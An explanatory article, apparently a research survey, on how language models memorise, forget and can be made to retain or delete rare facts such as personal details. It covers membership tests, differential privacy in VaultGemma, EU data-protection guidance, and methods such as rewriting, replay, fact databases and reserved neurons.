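Huang and colleagues' experiment with new passages suggests that anyone is unlikely to be able to extract a page about Maren Tolvik word for word if it appears only once in the training data.

Her page might still be slightly easier to detect than an unseen one. In the 8-billion-weight Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens, the best of four simple membership tests ranked a biography seen once above an unseen one in 57% of comparisons. This rose to 69% for biographies seen four times and 90% for those seen 16 times. A result of 57% is too weak to identify most people reliably, though a few may be much easier to detect.

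Even knowing whether a model trained on someone's text can reveal private information if the text comes from a sensitive source. An attacker who learns that a model trained on someone's post in a support forum for people with a particular illness may be able to infer something about that person's health without seeing the post.

The model might also guess details correctly without remembering the page. Hubble models that had never trained on the inserted biographies could often infer a person's nationality from their name. A model might likewise guess that Tolvik is Norwegian, even after forgetting her page, because of what it has learned about names in general.

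### A guarantee that covers every attack

Differential privacy limits what any attack could learn from one piece of training data, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It requires changes to the training method itself. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for any two datasets that differ in one protected unit, such as a page, and for any set of possible outcomes:

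P(outcome with the unit) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the unit) + δ

The limit must also hold with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ allows a tiny chance that the limit fails.

Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of unseen sequences can correctly flag at most 7.4% of those in the training data. Someone who initially thought a sequence had a 50% chance of being in the data could become at most 88% sure that it was.

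Jagielski and colleagues calculate that the attack on their image model, after its precision had fallen to about 65%, was consistent with an ε of about 0.6. This doesn't show that their model is more private than VaultGemma, whose ε of 2 is an upper limit for all attacks. The 0.6 reflects only what one attack achieved, and another might do better.

To achieve this, the training program limits the length of each sequence's gradient, which caps its influence on an update, and then adds random noise. For VaultGemma, the noise in any one direction had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the largest possible contribution from a single sequence. A pattern that appears in thousands of the roughly 518,000 sequences in a batch can still stand out from this noise, but a detail that appears in only one is much harder to learn.

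Choosing batches at random adds further protection. Judging by the published dataset and batch sizes, each sequence entered only about one batch in 25,000.

In a blog post, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that VaultGemma essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally give one that appears in many. The guarantee therefore protects individual sequences rather than people. If Tolvik's home town appears on seven pages, the combined limit is roughly e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which gives no useful protection. Copies of a page also count separately, and some documents appeared in VaultGemma's data up to seven times. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting all of a user's data as one unit would be better where developers can tell which data belongs to whom.

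Even a perfect privacy guarantee for Tolvik's page would not stop a model from guessing her nationality, because a model trained without the page could make the same guess.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues also prompted VaultGemma with the openings of about a million training texts and found no memorisation, even when they counted outputs that differed slightly from the original. They found some memorisation in every earlier Gemma model they tested that lacked differential privacy. This test mainly detects text that a model has memorised strongly, so the formal guarantee is better evidence about pages that occur only once.

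### What private training costs

The noise that protects rare personal details also makes it harder for a model to learn rare facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write Wikipedia articles and used another model to check the claims against the real articles. The table combines some of their results with scores from Google's tests. Gemma 3 is a similar-sized model without differential privacy, and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

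| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 68.0% | 77.4% | 70.5% |
| Correct claims in articles about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct claims in articles about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

VaultGemma lost more on trivia than on everyday reasoning. Sinha and McKenna describe it as roughly as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe than VaultGemma, so differential privacy does not explain the whole gap between them. VaultGemma also did worse on the Wikipedia tests than Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture but has about twice as many weights.

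On the science articles, VaultGemma made no more correct claims than GPT-2, even though all of the articles were written after GPT-2's training and VaultGemma's data probably included them. The automatic checker was imperfect, but in a separate comparison of fine-tuned models, human reviewers also found more unsupported claims in the privately trained model's output.

Ramesh and colleagues then trained GPT-2 on 30 invented facts, varying how often each appeared. Without added noise, the model learned facts that appeared 15 times in total. At an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 900 times. At an ε of 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even after 900 occurrences.

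These thresholds do not apply directly to large-scale pretraining. VaultGemma has a stricter ε of 2 and still answers some trivia questions correctly, probably because a common fact can stand out from the noise in its much larger batches. Sinha and McKenna found that the ratio of noise to batch size largely determines how well a private model learns. They recommend training a much smaller model, with much larger batches, than developers would otherwise use.

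No larger model with fully private pretraining seems to have followed VaultGemma. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, gives VaultGemma as its pretraining example, and Ramesh and colleagues were still using that model in September 2026. Google has also used the software to fine-tune models with several billion weights. Private fine-tuning takes less computation but protects only the fine-tuning data, so anything the model memorised during ordinary pretraining may remain in it.

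### The limits of placing sensitive data early

Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training, based on the timing experiments described earlier. Those experiments used only models with 1 billion weights. Larger Hubble models memorised texts after fewer occurrences, so they might also retain more of the data placed early in training.

A model has more time to forget examples it sees early in training, but Jagielski and colleagues found no consistent effect of timing on how fast it forgets them. Their image model took somewhat longer to forget examples inserted later in training, while their language model showed little difference between canaries inserted 10% and 50% of the way through.

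The learning rate can also cancel the advantage, as it did in the OLMo 2 run that Banaei and colleagues studied. When Jagielski and colleagues cut the image model's learning rate tenfold, examples inserted just before the cut stayed memorised much longer than those inserted just after, because the later updates were too small to disturb them.

Some data must come last in training, so changing the order does not remove the risk. Jagielski and colleagues suggest concentrating other protections on the final examples. For many models, those examples are the fine-tuning data, which may include customer records or private conversations.

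If a developer publishes checkpoints saved during training, an attacker can examine the model as it was soon after it processed the sensitive text. Jagielski and colleagues assume that the developer releases only the final model, and cite earlier work showing that attacks succeed more often when attackers can see repeated updates.

A developer must identify sensitive data before placing it early in training, and removing it would usually protect people better. Early placement makes more sense for text that is useful for training but too extensive to check fully for personal details. Even then, the same details may recur on later pages, or later text containing the same names may make the model more likely to reproduce them, as in Borkar and colleagues' experiment with email addresses.

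### What regulators say about personal data in a model's weights

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous information, so developers' legal duties depend partly on whether a trained model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which works to ensure that national authorities apply the GDPR consistently, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities should decide case by case.

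The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is "insignificant", and so is the likelihood that a user could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

The first condition explicitly includes probabilistic extraction. A developer who shows only that a model's single most likely answer contains no personal data would therefore probably not meet it, since repeated attempts might produce some. Average rates of forgetting would also be weak evidence, because a few people's details could be easy to extract even when the average is high. The EDPB lists evidence that authorities may consider, including tests of the model's resistance to current attacks and steps to limit the personal data collected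 for training.

Suppose a developer unlawfully trains a model on personal data, then makes the model anonymous. If the developer can show that running the model involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to its operation. If the model still retains personal data, the original violation may affect whether anyone can lawfully use it.

The EDPB's opinion leaves national authorities a lot of discretion. The lawyer Nils Lölfing counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in it, and expects authorities to reach different conclusions (*EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*).

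In 2026 the EDPB published further guidance in draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which was open for public comment until 30 October. According to Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'*, the draft treats the same data as anonymous for one organisation and personal for another if they have different means of identifying people. If authorities apply this to language models, a company that can inspect a model's weights might have different duties from one that can only send it questions. Jagielski and colleagues similarly found that the success of an attack depends on what the attacker knows.

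Other recent guidance addresses how developers collect data. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend excluding websites that structurally contain certain types of data, filtering what remains and replacing real data with synthetic data where feasible. The UK's Information Commission published its expectations for generative AI developers in October 2026. Jameson writes in *Mind the gap* that UK and EU guidance broadly agree but differ in practical detail, including on documentation and on especially sensitive categories of data.

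The GDPR also gives people a right to have their personal data erased, which is hard to apply to a trained model. Wei and colleagues tried three methods of making their largest Hubble model unlearn half of the biographies that had appeared 256 times in its training data, while keeping the other half. All three weakened the model's memory of the chosen biographies, but also of those it was supposed to keep.

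## How can rare knowledge be kept on purpose?

Developers can train a model on rare facts more often and in more varied wording, repeat old text at intervals, or store the facts outside the weights that every training document changes. Models have answered obscure questions much better after training on hundreds of rewrites of a source, or when they could look facts up in a database. Repeating old text during pretraining has helped only slightly so far. All of these methods can also preserve rare personal details, and only some make those details easy to remove later.

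### More occurrences in more varied wording

Upsampling means including a source in the training data more often than it would naturally occur. This shortens the gaps between occurrences, so the model forgets less of what it learned from one before it sees the next. But a model that trains repeatedly on the same sentences may learn to recite them without learning to answer questions about them.

According to Zucchet and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li's 2023 study of invented biographies found that varied wording was crucial for turning memorised text into usable knowledge. Adding "celebrities", people who appear far more often than others, also helped, even though everyone else had only one version of their biography.

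Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, compared several ways of adding occurrences. They took 3,449 questions with Wikipedia sources from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions designed to be difficult. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B further on the relevant articles, or on about 4 billion words of text that a model had generated from them. In their own method, Active Reading, the model first proposes ways to study a particular article, such as putting its events on a timeline, and then writes a new text using each one.

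| Further training | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| The articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

Active Reading did about as well as putting the relevant article in the original model's prompt, which gave a score of 65.9%. A larger model scored 90.6% with the article, so there was still room to improve.

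Lin and colleagues think diversity explains the differences, because the Active Reading texts about an article shared fewer phrases with one another. Coverage doesn't explain them, because every kind of generated text contained most of the answers, and the generated questions contained the most. Text that the 8-billion-weight model wrote for itself worked slightly better than text from a 70-billion-weight model, so the knowledge didn't come from a stronger model.

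*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) uses a similar method called EntiGraph. A program lists the people, places and other entities in a document, then prompts GPT-4 to write about how they are connected. This turned 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million. After further training on this synthetic text, Llama 3 8B answered more questions about the sources correctly, and each doubling of the text raised its accuracy by about the same amount. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), training on the full set gave 80% of the improvement the model would have gained from having the sources available when answering.

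### What rewriting costs

Both experiments used a small body of text chosen in advance. Lin and colleagues based their questions on articles that make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia, and recall fell substantially when they added 4 or 16 times as many other articles. The models often confused related facts. When asked who won a particular award in 2010, one model answered Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year.

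Lin and colleagues largely solved this problem by raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0003 and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. They kept the number of steps on the chosen articles at 5,000 and lengthened the run until those articles made up only 2.5% of it. Accuracy first fell, then recovered. The recovery is surprising because in the Hubble models more unrelated text meant less memorisation. Lin and colleagues do not identify the cause.

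They then applied Active Reading to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, generating a trillion tokens. A model with 8 billion weights trained on these tokens four times, along with an equal amount of ordinary text. Its score on the full SimpleQA set rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, above the 17.1% of Llama 3.1 405B. It also improved slightly on two easier sets of questions. The SimpleQA gain was much smaller than in the experiment with the chosen articles, although the original model had scored about the same on the full set and on the questions used in that experiment.

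The run used 8 trillion tokens, more than half as many as Meta originally used to train Llama 3. Pouransari and colleagues count about 4 billion tokens in English Wikipedia, so Active Reading expanded it to about 250 times its original size. Expanding a web collection of 15 trillion tokens at the same rate would produce nearly 4,000 trillion. Developers therefore have to decide which sources are worth expanding, and they are unlikely to choose an obscure page about Maren Tolvik.

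The questions were obscure, but the facts were probably not as rare as hers. Lin and colleagues note that every major model will have trained on information from Wikipedia several times.

### Replaying old text

Replay shows the model a fact more often without rewriting any text. Liao and colleagues tested it while training GPT-2 on a shuffled mixture of web text. Every 100 steps, they drew a random batch of earlier passages containing names and trained the model on it again. They replayed each passage at most five times. Training on each replayed batch once adds about 1% to the compute for the run, and training on it five times adds about 5%.

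With one repeat, M_ex (how often the model produces the right name from context) rose from 0.527% to 0.550%. This increase is about 2% of the improvement from retraining the finished model on the test passages.

We would expect a small gain at this rate. If 1% of batches are replays drawn at random from everything so far, the average document has about a 1% chance of being replayed. Replaying only passages with names raises the chance for those passages, but most rare facts still don't appear a second time.

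Choosing which passages to replay can also backfire. When the program picked earlier passages that resembled the current batch, M_ex fell to 0.459%, below the score without replay. Liao and colleagues suspect that this method kept replaying a narrow set of passages.

Replay worked better on a small set of difficult passages. After intensive initial training on them, the model trained on them five times in a row every 1,000 steps. Its scores dropped after each session, but the peaks and low points rose over time. This used less compute and was more effective than training on the passages 100 times at the start.

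The experiment tried only one interval, so it doesn't show which spacing is best. According to the line Chang and colleagues fitted for OLMo, a model keeps about 60% of a new gain after 100 steps and 35% after 1,000. Shorter intervals should therefore preserve more, but reviewing the same passages every 100 steps takes ten times as many reviews as every 1,000.

Replay can protect only a limited amount of text because it takes up part of the training batches. If a developer devoted 5% of Pythia's batches to replay and returned to each passage once every 1,000 steps, they could cover about 100 million tokens, or 0.03% of the training data. Like rewriting, replay suits material that someone has already judged important.

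### Looking facts up in a database

A model doesn't have to retain a fact if it can look it up, as Kandpal and colleagues' retrieval experiments showed for ordinary models. Limited-memory language models are also trained in a way that discourages them from storing the facts.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. They used a language model to mark facts throughout Wikipedia and built a database of 54.6 million entries, each linking an entity and a relation to a value. An entry for Maren Tolvik would link her name and "place of birth" to "Hammerfest". In the training text, a lookup request and its result appear before the fact. Training leaves the result out of the loss, so the model learns when to make a request but is not directly trained to predict the answer. When the finished model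 writes a request, a program finds the closest entry and inserts its value.

In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the written request with a vector taken from the model's internal state, which can carry more of the context. (Yair Feldman is not the Feldman whose argument about one-off examples appeared earlier.) The models in the table have 382 million weights in the first study and 360 million in the second.

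| Study and test | Ordinary model | With database | Database switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: correct claims in biographies | 14.0% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues: completing factual statements | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% |
| Feldman and colleagues: PopQA, mostly obscure entities | 16.2% | 46.5% | 13.5% |
| Feldman and colleagues: SimpleQA | 0.3% | 21.2% | 0.7% |

Both teams found that general language ability stayed about the same. In principle, the method removes the disadvantage of rare facts, since a fact needs only one entry however many pages mention it. Neither team sorted its results by how often each fact appeared in the training data, and both mainly tested the kind of knowledge found on Wikipedia.

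The database has to be large, and Feldman and colleagues' biggest has 2.2 billion entries. If each compressed search key takes 96 bytes, the keys alone need about 200 gigabytes, while the model's weights need less than one. A developer also has to mark the facts throughout the training set. Even then, searches can retrieve the wrong entry, which caused most of one model's errors on PopQA. Forcing the model to search before answering raised scores by up to 9.3 percentage points.

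### Do deleted facts disappear?

A developer removes a fact from such a system by deleting its entry. Raeesi and Roed tested this in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026), using Zhao and colleagues' model with 382 million weights. In 12,228 tests, they deleted a fact along with its known aliases, then asked the model for it with lookups on and off.

The model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time with lookups off. With lookups on, how often it did so depended on what else the database contained. The researchers used the published database and several small ones of their own.

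| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Published database | About 46% | 0.7% |
| One plain entry per fact | About 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under other names | About 33% | 6.2% |
| Similar entries with different answers added | About 46% | 7.2% |
| Other entries with the same answer added | About 33% | 13.6% |

In the last case, deleting the entry for the capital of the United States left another that gave Washington, D.C. as the "seat of government", which the search found instead. After deletion, the model's accuracy was about two fifths of what it had been before.

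The 0.11% figure probably understates what remains in the weights. Zhao and colleagues' model still completed 38.5% of factual statements with its database off, although some of those answers were easy to guess and the scoring accepted the right word anywhere in the first five. In the audit, a failed lookup returned "unknown", which may have made the model less likely to answer.

Zhao and colleagues provide more direct evidence that leaving answers out of the loss works. When they trained a model on invented author profiles, its loss on the looked-up answers stayed high throughout. But they acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights. It probably comes partly from mentions that the marking process missed, which the model trains on as usual.

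### Weights reserved for related documents

Developers can also keep facts in the model and protect some of its weights from unrelated updates. Pouransari and colleagues, at Apple, combined a small model with a large bank of extra weights. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, then split every group into 16 smaller ones three times, giving 65,536 groups at the fourth and lowest level. Each group can have its own block of weights. A document updates only the shared model and the blocks for its own groups, so a third-level block receives updates about 4,096 times less often than the shared weights, and from similar documents.

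When the model answers a question, a program fetches the blocks that match the question's topic. For a model with 1.4 billion weights, the program fetched 153 million weights from a bank of 21 billion. Average accuracy on tests of specific knowledge rose from 49.7% to 54.9%. The same model scored 51.3% with a general-purpose block of equal size, so most of the gain came from fetching the right block rather than from extra training. Accuracy on common knowledge also improved.

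The extra weights added less than 10% to the time needed to generate 40 tokens. Training a smaller version took less than 1.7 times the computation needed to train the small model alone. The main drawback is storage, since the largest bank takes up about 42 gigabytes.

The most striking result is for atomic numbers, where accuracy on the roughly 24 elements that the training data mentions least rose from 17% to 83%. These are only a few dozen facts, all on one topic, which makes it easy to find the right block. Even obscure elements also appear on many web pages. Llama 3.2 1B gave the correct answer for 96.6% of all the atomic numbers without a memory bank, so an ordinary small model can learn most of them.

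In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) reserved neurons for individual sources. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. In each feed-forward layer, 500 neurons are active for every article, and another 100 come from a pool of 8,000. The article's title determines which 100, so any one neuron in the pool is active for only 1.25% of articles.

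The facts in these experiments most like Maren Tolvik's home town are those found in a single article, although the model trained on each article seven times. It scored about as well on these facts as an ordinary model of the same size, and its general language scores were also similar, so the design made rare knowledge removable without improving overall retention. In smaller tests, retention improved when articles shared fewer neurons or when each article had more neurons. The researchers also specified which article's neurons to use, whereas a deployed system would have to work that out from the question.

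### Personal details are rare facts too

A training method can't distinguish a private fact, such as Tolvik's home town, from a public one, such as a bassist's band. Rewriting her page would strengthen the model's memory of her details and their link to her name, as rewording seems to have done for the biographies in the Hubble models. Replaying the page would also give the model less time to forget her. Developers can reduce the risk by using these methods only on sources they have checked, but that doesn't protect people whose details appear in those sources.

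A database makes personal details easier to find and delete, but also easier to retrieve until someone deletes them. One mention is enough to create an entry, whereas an ordinary model would probably forget a detail mentioned only once. Raeesi and Roed's results show that to delete a detail fully, the developer must also find other entries that lead to the same answer.

Reserved weights offer similar control. When Pouransari and colleagues blocked the best-matching sixteenth of a memory bank, accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. They describe this result as preliminary, and blocking that much of the bank would remove far more than one person's details.

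Ghosal and colleagues come closest to removing a single source cleanly. When they switched off an article's neurons and used those of the most similar article instead, the model lost the facts unique to the first article, doing about as well on them as a model that had never trained on it. The model kept facts that other articles also contained. In a separate test, they removed the Harry Potter books and then trained the model further on part of the text. It relearned the rest no faster than a model that had never trained on the books learned it. After a standard unlearning method, fewer than ten training steps undid the removal.

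Reserving neurons for particular texts does not always isolate them this well. In their earlier work on memorisation sinks, Ghosal and colleagues found that removing the reserved neurons closed just over half the gap in loss between repeated and unseen texts.

Switching neurons off also leaves the information in the weights, so anyone with a copy of the model could switch the neurons back on. A developer could set them to zero permanently, but about 75,000 articles share each neuron in the pool. If each article's neurons are chosen at random, deleting 55 articles this way would remove about half of the pool.

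The method also removes information by source rather than by person. A removal request has to match a source that the developer defined before training. If seven articles give Tolvik's home town, removing one of them leaves the fact in the model.
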